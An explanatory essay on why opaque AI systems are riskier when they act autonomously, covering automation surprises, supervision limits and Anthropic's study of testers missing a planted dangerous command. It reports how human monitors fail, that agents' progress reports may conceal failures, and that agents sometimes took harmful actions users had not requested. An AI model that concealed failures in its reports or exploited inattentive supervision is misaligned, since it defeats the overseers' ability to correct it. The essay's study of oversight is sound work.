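# Opacity in AI systems and the danger of letting them act on their own

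## What do opacity, autonomy and supervision mean?

An AI system is opaque when the people who build, run, supervise or regulate it cannot tell how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. The term came to AI research from the philosophy of science, where it described computer simulations too long for any scientist to check by hand. Today it mostly concerns machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Credit scoring and medical image analysis often use machine learning, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are built with it. Many of these systems only produce a score or an answer, which a person then uses or ignores. Others, such as agents, also take actions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

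Philosophers, lawyers and arms-control negotiators use slightly different terms when they write about opaque systems that can act. Autonomy is a system's capacity to carry out consequential steps without a person deciding each one. Supervision, which many authors call oversight, means watching a system and being able to correct or stop it. Opacity needs a longer definition because the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another.

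### Opaque to whom?

Suppose a bank's software rejects a credit card application. The applicant hears only that the system has decided, although the bank could look up the reasons. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls this shallow opacity. He treats opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system, so the same system can be opaque to one person and not to another. If the bank's own analysts do not know the reasons either, Müller calls this standard or "black box" opacity. If no analyst could find them, even with the best efforts, he calls it deep opacity.

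Software can therefore be opaque to its user but clear to its developer, as in the bank's case. It can also be opaque to both, or to neither, like a scoring sheet with six published rules. It can even be opaque only to its original developer, as may happen when a company buys a program and rewrites its rules in-house. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of how astronomers produce pictures of black holes, uses the word "perspectival" for opacity that arises only for some users of an algorithm.

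One reader objected, roughly, that this would make a refrigerator opaque, since most owners have no idea how it works. The objection was addressed to the philosopher Eric Schliesser in the comments on *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), an essay about language models. Schliesser replied that it depends on the circumstances, because the opacity he has in mind is relative to the responsible agent, meaning whoever has to answer for the process. Another commenter added that dairy experts can trace the fault when a batch of milk spoils, and that the customer's ignorance doesn't matter.

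The term "opacity" in Schliesser's title comes from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Most later work adopts or amends his definition. He calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowing whether the result is right. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) The definition specifies a time because research can remove opacity. Humphreys also calls a process *essentially* opaque to anyone whose nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all the relevant elements. He thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because they involve too many computations, done too fast, for any person or group to follow.

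In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys's definition doesn't settle which elements are relevant. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large pieces, a scientist can know the result of each, and the simulation stops being opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque *to the degree* that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for AI because it lets us compare the opacity of a very long spreadsheet with that of a language model, which an all-or-nothing test would put in the same class. Beisbart adds that when people call a system opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability.

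Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some of the opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the observer's limits. The relational definition can still hold, because it concerns whether a given person can follow a system, not what stands in the way.

### Where opacity comes from

Discussions of what causes opacity usually start with Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines and credit scores. Some are opaque because a company or state deliberately keeps their workings secret, and some because the people they affect lack the technical knowledge to understand them. Some are opaque because of the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful, which remains an obstacle even for a skilled reader with full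 access. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this last form as a variant of Humphreys' opacity.

In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) classifies opacity in nearly the same way. He calls opacity *proprietary* when an owner restricts knowledge of a system to protect an investment. His example is COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from one to ten on how likely they are to offend again. Its maker regards the algorithm as a trade secret, so a Wisconsin defendant named Eric Loomis could see his scores but not how the program had reached them. *Complex* opacity belongs to systems that only specialists can follow, often because different parties have added to them over the years. *Natural* opacity comes with deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. The programmers of AlphaGo,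 Google's program for the board game Go, could not explain how it found the strategies that beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Chesterman separates these types for a legal reason. A court can order disclosure or call an expert, but neither step makes a naturally opaque system understandable.

Burrell and Chesterman differ a little over expertise, since she attributes the problem to the reader's lack of it and he attributes it to the system's difficulty. If opacity is a relation between a system and a person, this difference matters little, because both accounts describe a mismatch between a program that needs a specialist and a person who is not one. It matters more that several causes can be present together. The user of a commercial language model may face all of them at once: the company keeps the model's internal numbers secret, the user could not understand them anyway, and the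 company's engineers understand them only partly. Secrecy can also hide the other causes. As long as the COMPAS algorithm remains a trade secret, an outsider cannot find out whether it would be hard to understand.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's approach from single algorithms to the institutions that govern AI, and identifies six forms of opacity. Four of them (proprietary, complexity, regulatory and epistemic) are features of the overseer's environment, so changing that environment changes what the overseer can see. The other two, adversarial and self-referential, depend on whether the governed entity can adapt its responses to being governed. Neither Burrell's list nor Chesterman's covers that possibility.

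### Why the makers cannot read their own network

A trade secret can keep outsiders from knowing how an AI system works. Less obviously, the engineers who built it may not know either, even though they can open the file and read every number in it.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the machinery. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions called neurons. Each neuron receives some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ that works as a kind of threshold:

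output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The output then feeds neurons in the next layer. Any one of these sums is school arithmetic.

The designers choose how many neurons there are and how they connect, but a training algorithm sets the weights. The weights start at more or less arbitrary values. The algorithm goes through examples with known answers, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names. Many times over, it measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the network also does well on examples not used in training, its makers usually put it to use.

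Nobody writes down what each weight in a trained network is for. In a lending program written by hand, an engineer can point to the line that refuses applicants below a certain income. A trained network has no such line, and whatever it has learned about income is generally spread across many weights that also help compute many other things. An engineer who looks up one weight and finds that it equals, say, 0.037 still doesn't know what it does.

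Stein and Raidl call this *prediction opacity*, meaning that people do not know which patterns in the world the finished function encodes. They distinguish it from *learning opacity*, which means that people do not understand how training produced the weights. They trace learning opacity to features that neural networks share with complex systems in nature. A small difference in the starting weights can grow into a large one. Training also feeds back on itself, because each correction depends on weights that earlier corrections produced. And the whole course of training is sensitive to the data. Even researchers with complete access struggle to explain some of what they observe, such as "grokking", in which a network rather abruptly starts to get new examples right long after it memorised its training examples.

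Because learning depends on these features, Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity "may" be irreducible. Their caution is fair, since they show that the obstacles are built into the method, not that nobody can get around them. Their analysis covers fairly simple networks that learn from labelled examples. Language models go through several further kinds of training, but these also rely on the same sort of repeated correction to the weights. Schliesser concludes that neither users nor engineers of current language models can survey the steps behind an output in real time, and that it is "by no means obvious" that they could always do so afterwards.

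Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque *in practice* when a person could understand it with more skill or time than they have. It may have too many weights and connections to examine, or its developer may retrain it every few weeks, making each version obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque *in principle* when no human, whether user or developer, is in a position to understand it. The mathematics or natural laws behind it may still be unknown, its layers may have no meaning that people can identify, or it may be able to rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which code ran. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

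Much of what Wood and Rebera call opacity in principle may turn out to be temporary. Mathematicians may yet discover the missing mathematics, and engineers could make a self-rewriting program keep a record of its changes. Humphreys' essential opacity is stricter, since it applies only when the observer's nature makes the knowledge permanently impossible to get.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with the absence of opacity. Interpretability is research that examines a model's internal numbers to try to work out what it computes. Explainability is being able to give a particular person a usable reason for a particular output, such as telling the credit-card applicant which debt counted against her. A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Transparency means disclosing information about a system or the organisation behind it, but the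 word is often used more loosely. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI that shares Chesterman's title, finds that people in international debates also use it to mean explainability, interpretability, predictability and reliability.

### Predicting without understanding

Predictability is how well a person can foresee what a system will do. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two demands that people make of AI. They want it to do what they expect, and to do so for reasons they can understand. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other.

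A system can be well understood and still be hard to predict. Stein and Raidl use the example of a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. Anyone who has studied mechanics can explain why the ball rolls, but which side it rolls down depends on a displacement that may be too small to measure. Some medicines, by contrast, are easier to predict than to explain. Chesterman notes that regulators let a drug onto the market when trials show a net benefit, even if it is unclear how the drug produces it. Doctors can then predict with some confidence how a large group of patients will fare, while having little idea why.

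Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of Google's program, won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. After those games, a spectator could predict the winner of the next one with near certainty and still have no idea where the next stone would go.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), UNIDIR's later summary of its own research, adds that neither quality is fixed or universally measurable. Both vary with the user's capacity to understand the system and with the environment it operates in. The weapons-policy group Article 36 links the two more closely, arguing that a system is not predictable to users who do not understand it well enough. The medicine shows that this is not always true. The claim is more plausible where conditions change, because past results are a guide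 only to similar conditions, and predicting a system's behaviour in other conditions requires some idea of why it behaves as it does.

### Degrees of autonomy

Spazian and colleagues describe autonomy as a system's "freedom and latitude in how it achieves its goals", and they stress that it is not binary. One way to grade it is by the role a human keeps. Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices. In the most restricted arrangement, it prepares each payment and a clerk approves it before any money moves. Engineers call this a human *in the loop*. With a human *on the loop*, the agent pays the invoices by itself while the clerk watches and can step in. The agent may also run overnight, when nobody is there. Wood and Rebera give a starker example of this last arrangement. When a weapon operates beyond the range of its operator's connection, there may be no one who can halt an attack once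 it has begun.

A single system can be at several of these points at once. The invoice agent might read e-mail unsupervised, pay small bills while the clerk watches, and need a signature for anything large. Some definitions therefore list the actions a system can execute autonomously, while others start from its technical attributes. Spazian and colleagues think the two approaches can be combined. Wood and Rebera use a narrower definition, under which a system is autonomous if it can execute tasks that normally require human judgment "without contemporaneous human input or oversight". Read strictly, this excludes the invoice agent when the clerk is watching. The graded sense is more useful for comparing systems because it distinguishes an agent that needs the clerk's approval for payments from one that the clerk only watches.

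Autonomy is also distinct from intelligence, which Spazian and colleagues define as a system's ability to determine the best course of action to achieve its goals. A chess program that suggests moves to an analyst has plenty of intelligence but hardly any autonomy, while a thermostat has the reverse. Systems do not become more autonomous just by improving, because humans choose to give machines more autonomy, according to the UNIDIR paper. Autonomy also varies independently of opacity. A thermostat acts on its own, but a competent electrician can understand exactly how it works. An image classifier may baffle its own developers even though it only displays labels on a screen.

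Supervising a system means both watching it and being able to intervene, and a person may be able to do only the first. Wood and Rebera point out that a person in or on the loop is not necessarily able to step in when needed. Their example is high-frequency trading, where no human is fast enough to intervene. A trader can watch the orders on a screen but cannot stop one that has already gone through.

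## Why is an opaque system more dangerous when it acts on its own?

A security service uses a machine-learning classifier to look for threats in camera footage, and the classifier flags an unarmed person. Its users could not have predicted the mistake, because they do not know which patterns the classifier responds to. Wood and Rebera compare two possible outcomes. If the classifier only makes recommendations, a staff member reviews the footage, sees no weapon and leaves the person alone. If it directs an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack the person.

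The classifier makes the same mistake in both cases, and its users understand it equally badly. But when it only makes recommendations, a mistake puts a wrong label on a screen, and a person has to act on it before anyone gets hurt, whereas in the weapon the label itself sets off the attack.

The footage is enough for the reviewer to catch the mistake without learning anything about the classifier. Human review can therefore make up for opacity if the reviewer has other evidence to compare with the output and enough time to look at it. In Wood and Rebera's example, the reviewer has plenty of both. A bank employee who reviews a prediction that a borrower will default in three years has no comparable evidence, and is more likely to need the system's reasons.

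A weapon with readable rules would still attack the wrong person if one of the rules were bad, but people can do more about a rule they can read. Suppose an engineer reads the rules before deployment and finds one that treats any long object at shoulder height as a rifle. The commander can then keep the weapon away from building sites, where people carry pipes. Even if nobody finds the rule until after the first mistake, people can then work out who else is in danger. Wood and Rebera note that users of an opaque system may be unable to set such limits, because they may not know which mistakes could occur or why. When an opaque system acts on its own, people are therefore less able to take precautions in advance, and nobody checks its output before it can cause harm.

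### What opacity hides

Opacity makes it harder to find out how often a system goes wrong, when it does, and whether it already has. This is a problem even though an opaque system need not make more mistakes than a readable one, and may well make fewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the techniques that made earlier prediction systems more accurate also made them harder to explain.

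People can measure how often a system fails without knowing how it works, but the failure rate they measure holds only under similar conditions. They can't easily judge which conditions are similar without knowing what the system responds to. According to a 2015 Defense One article on autonomous weapons, testers can harden a system only against known risks, and unanticipated situations are especially likely when an enemy is trying to jam or deceive it.

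Agents are harder to test than classifiers. Developers want agents to handle many kinds of task without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, as Mitchell and colleagues note. Testing many-step behaviour also costs much more than testing single answers, and most organisations that deploy agents cannot afford to test them thoroughly.

Even an accurate error rate may leave out what an operator most needs to know, which is when the system is likely to fail. In an invented example, a classifier gets 0.1% of images wrong in clear weather and 10% wrong in fog, and one image in eleven is foggy, so the overall error rate is 1%. An operator who knows about the fog can switch the system off in foggy weather and avoid about nine-tenths of the errors, while one who knows only the overall rate must either accept all of the errors or stop using the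 system. An operator could easily suspect fog, but a neural network's errors might instead depend on something nobody thought to record, such as the make of the camera.

Opacity also delays the discovery of errors, because a wrong output often looks like a right one. The delay tends to be longer for a system that runs continuously. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) contrasts such systems with ordinary software, where a user makes a request, sees the response and so keeps track of what the program is doing. A continuously running agent acts between human observations. By the time somebody notices a problem, the agent may have made the decisions that led to it long ago, with nobody watching. There may also be no single faulty decision to find, because several decisions that each looked reasonable can add up to a bad result.

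If a person has to approve each action, someone at least has a chance to notice an error first. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, finds that greater autonomy leaves users fewer opportunities to intervene before an action takes effect and makes failures harder to reverse. In one of its examples, an Asian student asked an image program to make her headshot look more professional, and the program lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This was insulting, but she could discard the picture. An agent told to update her online profiles might have posted it on several sites before she saw it.

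A system can be autonomous without being opaque, as the thermostat is, but in agents built on language models, autonomy and opacity tend to increase together. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents in which separate components plan, carry out and evaluate the work, and say that interactions between these components can obscure important information before anyone sees an output. An agent may also call a tool with the wrong settings or misreport what the tool returned, and later steps then build on the error. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that when systems plan and act over long periods, opacity becomes "a first-order failure mode rather than a peripheral concern". This conclusion is more convincing for an agent that can move money than for one that sorts holiday photographs, where it may be too strong.

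### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A simple formula separates the quantities involved. If a system takes n actions, gets a share p of them wrong, and its supervisors catch a share d of the errors in time, then on average

uncaught errors = n × p × (1 − d)

A system that takes 10,000 actions with a 1% error rate (again, invented figures) makes 100 errors on average. At that same accuracy, 10 errors get through if supervisors catch 90% of them, 60 if they catch 40%, and all 100 if nobody is checking.

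Autonomy reduces d and usually increases n. A clerk who has to approve every payment can perhaps manage 200 a day, which also limits the number of wrong payments. Without the clerk, that limit disappears. Opacity can also reduce d when the supervisor could spot an error only from the system's reasons. And it makes p uncertain, so the organisation may not know which of these outcomes to expect.

The same formula can support letting the machine act alone. With no supervisor, a system with an error rate of 0.1% leaves 10 uncaught errors, as many as the less accurate system with a very good supervisor. Removing the human therefore does no overall harm if the automation is accurate enough. But somebody has to establish that the error rate is 0.1% in the conditions where the system will run, and opacity makes this hard.

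An average also hides how errors are distributed. Suppose two systems each take 10,000 actions. One makes unrelated mistakes on 1% of them. The other normally makes none, but there is a 1% chance that some condition where it runs, such as the make of the cameras, triggers a flaw that ruins every action. Both make 100 errors on average, but a test of a few thousand actions will reveal the first system's mistakes almost immediately, and will reveal the second system's flaw only if the test includes that condition.

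The harm from a repeated flaw depends largely on how soon somebody finds it. A hidden flaw that produces 50 wrong actions an hour will have caused 100 errors if someone discovers it after 2 hours, and 3,600 if it takes 3 days. Opacity lengthens the delay because people do not know what to look for, and autonomy lengthens it because nobody checks each action. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021), an opinion piece against autonomous weapons, likens the difference between human and algorithmic error to that between mailing a letter and tweeting, and imagines a single targeting algorithm in use across a continent. It borrows the weapons analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of such a failure to a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the soldier has released the trigger. The piece is polemical, but its comparison of human and algorithmic error is fair, since soldiers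 will not all misjudge the same target for the same reason at the same moment.

The formula treats each action as separate, so it understates the risk from agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents work through chains of decisions that can amplify small errors into large consequences. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps and corrects none of its errors, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the true figure may be lower. But if an agent misreads an invoice at step three and nobody notices, it may complete the remaining seventeen steps perfectly and still pay the wrong company.

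The formula also leaves out how severe each error is. Ten uncaught errors in a film recommender hardly matter, but an error in an autonomous weapon can kill. Article 36 gives severity as the reason why opacity is a particularly acute problem in such weapons.

Some protection is possible without understanding the system. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. The Defense One article proposes "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons on the same principle. Such a mechanism can prevent 100 errors from becoming 3,600, but only if a person or machine can detect the errors. A plunging share price is public, but a bank may never learn that its software wrongly rejected an applicant if that person leaves without complaining.

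### Machines that work faster than people can understand them

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of control and communication in machines, worried about this delay decades ago. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, disputed the idea that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. His example was checkers programs that kept a record of past games and adjusted the numerical weights they gave to features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener thought that such techniques leave designers and operators without "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

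Wiener allowed that people might be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it only long after it had finished its task, when criticism was useless. So his argument does not depend on Humphreys' essential opacity, or on the view that nobody will ever explain neural networks. If a system acts in a second and a research team needs a week to explain its decision, the explanation removes some of the opacity and may help with the next version, but it comes too late to prevent the action.

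Wiener also saw that an off switch is not enough. A person with locomotor ataxia, a loss of coordination, may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because the body does not register its own position. Wiener compared this to running a machine that handles incoming data faster than people can. The operators may be able to stop it, yet "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Similarly, in the invoice agent example, the clerk could stop a payment but has no reason to.

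One of Wiener's examples fits his argument poorly because it has little to do with speed or opacity. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He had plenty of time to notice the surplus, but he set the wrong goal and did not monitor the results. Wiener's general advice still covers this case. He wrote that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

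David Woods, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, applies Wiener's warnings to AI agents in the slides for a talk, *When AI Agents Misbehave* (Woods, 2025). He cites Wiener's concern about "literal-minded" machines, which cannot detect whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a machine may do exactly what would be right in the situation it has wrongly inferred. Woods adds that more capable agents will do more damage when this happens. This point holds even if agents misbehave less often.

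### Automation surprises

Wiener reasoned from principle and a few examples. Researchers later found much the same problem in airliner cockpits. Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), in *Automation surprises*, describe situations in which an automated flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. A year later Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summarised the results of simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and accident investigations. They found that automation surprises are most likely when three conditions come together:

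- the automated system acts without immediately preceding directions from a person;
- the person has gaps in their mental model of how the system works in different situations;
- the person gets weak feedback about what the system is doing and what it will do next.

The first condition is autonomy. The other two are forms of opacity to the pilot, although the engineers who wrote the software could have explained it line by line. A system can therefore be dangerous in this way even if its makers understand it, as long as the person who is supposed to intervene does not.

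Woods and Sarter list questions pilots asked about their equipment, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A mode is a setting that determines how the system will respond, and some cockpit systems changed modes by themselves, based on sensor readings and their own internal logic. Crews generally realized that they had misunderstood the system when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than by reading the displays. By then there might be too little time to recover.

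In the cockpit studies, most breakdowns in coordination between crew and automation had no significant consequences, which Woods and Sarter attribute largely to the skill of the people involved. Pilots avoided features they distrusted and warned one another about the rest. One training manager told the researchers that the most important thing to learn was "when to click it off". An autonomous system with no human operator lacks this protection. An airline can also, in principle, correct a pilot's mental model of the automation through better training, but a company that deploys a large neural network has no complete account of how the network works to base such training on.

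*Normal accidents theory* is a related idea from the study of industrial and military disasters. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the theory traces accidents to systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled, in which a small mishap can quickly become a large one. Tight coupling calls for a central authority that can respond fast, but complexity calls for the opposite, local staff who understand how the system works. Opacity and autonomy resemble complexity and tight coupling, but are worse in one respect, because a very opaque system that acts alone may have no local staff who understand it, and a central authority may hear of the mishap only after it has spread.

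### Deciding everything in advance

If nobody is present when a system acts, its designers have to decide beforehand what it should do. The philosopher Mihály Héder (2020) examines this problem with self-driving cars in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*. He starts from the Moral Machine, an online survey that has collected over 40 million answers about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The survey presents each crash as a choice between two certain outcomes. Héder objects that design teams never have that certainty, because engineers do not know which situations the car will meet, whether it will perceive them correctly, or exactly how it will respond. He calls this the *design-time knowledge gap*.

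The gap comes from the opacity of both the environment and the system itself. Neural networks contribute to the system's opacity, but Héder thinks a car would be hard to predict even without them. For example, processors slow down when they get hot, so a car may recognise a situation less well on a hot day than on a cool one. He also imagines two cars that differ only in colour. The grey one hits more pedestrians than the yellow one because it is harder to see, though nothing in the design documents distinguishes the two.

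Human drivers conceal this problem. If drivers of grey cars hit more people, the law still treats each accident as the act of a particular driver, who was there and could have braked. Without a driver, designers have to make that driver's decisions months earlier, and they can only guess at the facts the driver would have seen. This explains why autonomy makes opacity matter more, and it does so more clearly than the formula, which counts the loss of a chance to catch errors. Héder points out that designers also have to know much more in advance about a system that is hard to know.

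Héder illustrates his argument with thought experiments, which do not show how large the gap is. He also overstates the argument a little when he says that every moral decision has to happen at design time. Manufacturers can release a car on a few streets, study what goes wrong and update the software, and he concludes that design has to proceed by repeated trials with people. This narrows the gap, though some of what the designers learn will come from accidents. He also suggests testing which systems people *feel* they can predict. That seems risky unless somebody also checks whether their predictions are right, because a system that behaves normally for a year will feel predictable even if it later behaves differently.

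### Is poor feedback the real problem?

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that automation causes trouble because it gives people too little feedback, not, as critics claimed, because there is too much automation. He notes that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread.

His best example is a fuel leak on a three-engined airliner. As fuel drained from one side, the autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel further and further, and nobody noticed. The second officer then saw a fuel reading that made no sense and told the captain, who found the wheel cocked to the right. By then the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. In a 1985 case, an autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled into a dive and lost 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered control.

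Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed the plane to the first officer instead of the autopilot. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated either way. But a human colleague would probably have remarked, well before the danger point, that the plane seemed to need more and more correction. A silent human can evidently be as dangerous as a silent autopilot. Norman describes a 1979 crash, involving no automation, in which the first officer did not realise that the captain had become incapacitated during the landing, because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground".

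This is a good objection to the view that autonomy is dangerous in itself, but a weaker one to the claim that autonomy is dangerous in combination with opacity, because poor feedback is one of the things that make a system opaque to its operator. Woods and Sarter include poor feedback among their three conditions, and they cite Norman to support their view that accidents come from poor coordination between people and machines. So the disagreement is mostly about the remedy. Norman wants automation that keeps people informed, and thinks this could make more automation acceptable.

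His remedy would only partly help in Wood and Rebera's second case. Suppose the weapon sends its operator a picture of each target and carries on without waiting for an answer. The operator sees that the first person was unarmed and shuts the weapon down. Feedback has prevented the flaw from causing more mistakes, but the first person is already dead. To save that person, the weapon would have to wait for an answer, which would make it less autonomous. Feedback is therefore a much better remedy for repeated or slowly developing errors, like the fuel leak, than for a single irreversible one.

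It also has to contain the right information. The autopilot's growing correction had a normal range, and Norman thought any competent programmer could write software to report when the correction left that range. But he did not know how to build a system that would notice the *next* problem, in some other part of the aircraft. "We do not know how to solve the general condition," he wrote. The problem is acute when a classifier mistakes an unarmed person for a threat, because it may assign the wrong label with high confidence, making its output look the same as a correct identification.

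Norman also thought that nobody yet knew how to make automatic equipment comment on its work as naturally and unobtrusively as a colleague does. Agents built on language models can now describe their progress in ordinary sentences, but they can also produce far too many. Mitchell and colleagues list the plans, tool calls, intermediate results and written reasoning that a supervisor would have to follow, and argue that this is often more than people can keep up with. They add that an agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports may conceal failures. An agent's progress report is another output of the same opaque system, unlike a first officer's report of seeing more and more correction, which is an observation.

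A fast system may leave people no time to act on even an accurate report. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman observes that a professional aircrew may have minutes to respond in an emergency, while a driver might have one second. He also says that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because people who watch it work for hundreds or thousands of hours become complacent. Such a supervisor still appears on the organisation chart, but d in the formula has fallen close to zero. On this view, partial automation with a bored human in charge could be worse than either no automation or full automation. This is a stronger argument against nominal supervision than for letting opaque systems run alone, because full automation, as Norman uses the term, would have to handle everything the human was there to handle.

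Recent AI policy proposals revive much of Norman's remedy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) recommends that regulators focus less on reviewing outputs afterwards and more on making a system's behaviour observable while it runs, perhaps with the authority to suspend it. It concedes that this is possible only with further automation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* leaves open whether people, simpler AI systems or other agents should do the auditing, because someone must also establish that any AI system that helps with an audit can be trusted.

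Norman's objection therefore refutes the claim that acting without a person is enough to make a system dangerous. An opaque system that acts alone can be acceptably safe if its errors are visible, develop slowly and are easy to undo. The argument from opacity still applies to systems whose errors look like successes, or whose first serious error can't be corrected once it happens.

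## Can a human supervisor catch what an opaque system gets wrong?

When a system's errors can look like successes, the usual safeguard is a person who checks its work. Psychologists doubted this arrangement long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, observed that engineers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

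Bainbridge doubts that operators can catch a system's errors, partly because human attention is limited. Laboratory studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers made operators copy readings into a log to keep them alert, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

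Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over, which they usually have to do when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than normal. They know less about the plant's current state, too. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation. Researchers now call this loss of skill and awareness the *out-of-the-loop* problem. *Automation bias* is a related tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, often without looking at the evidence behind it.

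All of this could happen with a machine that its operator understands perfectly, but one of Bainbridge's ironies does concern opacity. People often give a job to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, more quickly and exactly. The operator then can't check in real time whether the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because an operator whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions can't know which ones to accept. Large neural networks do not meet her condition for making the task possible, which is that the computer must decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

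For many tasks, a human supervisor may still be able to catch an opaque system's mistakes, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules can check a finished sudoku, even one they could never have solved. A lot therefore depends on whether supervisors have evidence they can check, as with the reviewer of the camera footage, and on whether they check it.

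Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, make a similar distinction between supervisors who stop watching the automation and those who fail to understand what it is doing, and so intervene wrongly, too late or not at all. The slides give a Tesla crash as an example of the first failure and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic as an example of the second. Shorter shifts might help a supervisor who has stopped watching, but they would do little for one who is watching and cannot understand the automation.

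### A dangerous command in plain view

The largest recent experiment on people who supervise AI agents is mostly about not looking. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different.)

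The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). They caught it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when it came after 50 or more other requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated classifier that blocks actions if they look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. The blocked commands included 800 that the testers had approved. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers blocked 6 of those, about 5%, so using both would have raised the total only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

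This comparison has limitations. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so a fair test would also need to count the harmless commands each side blocked.

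Some evidence from real work supports this. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and looked for seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. It found them in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own settings, so part of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of users.

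The experiment shows very little about opacity. The dangerous command was on the screen in a form a programmer could read, and it would have been just as dangerous coming from a program everyone understood. The testers missed it because they did not read it or did not think about what they read, so a better explanation of how the model works internally would not have helped them.

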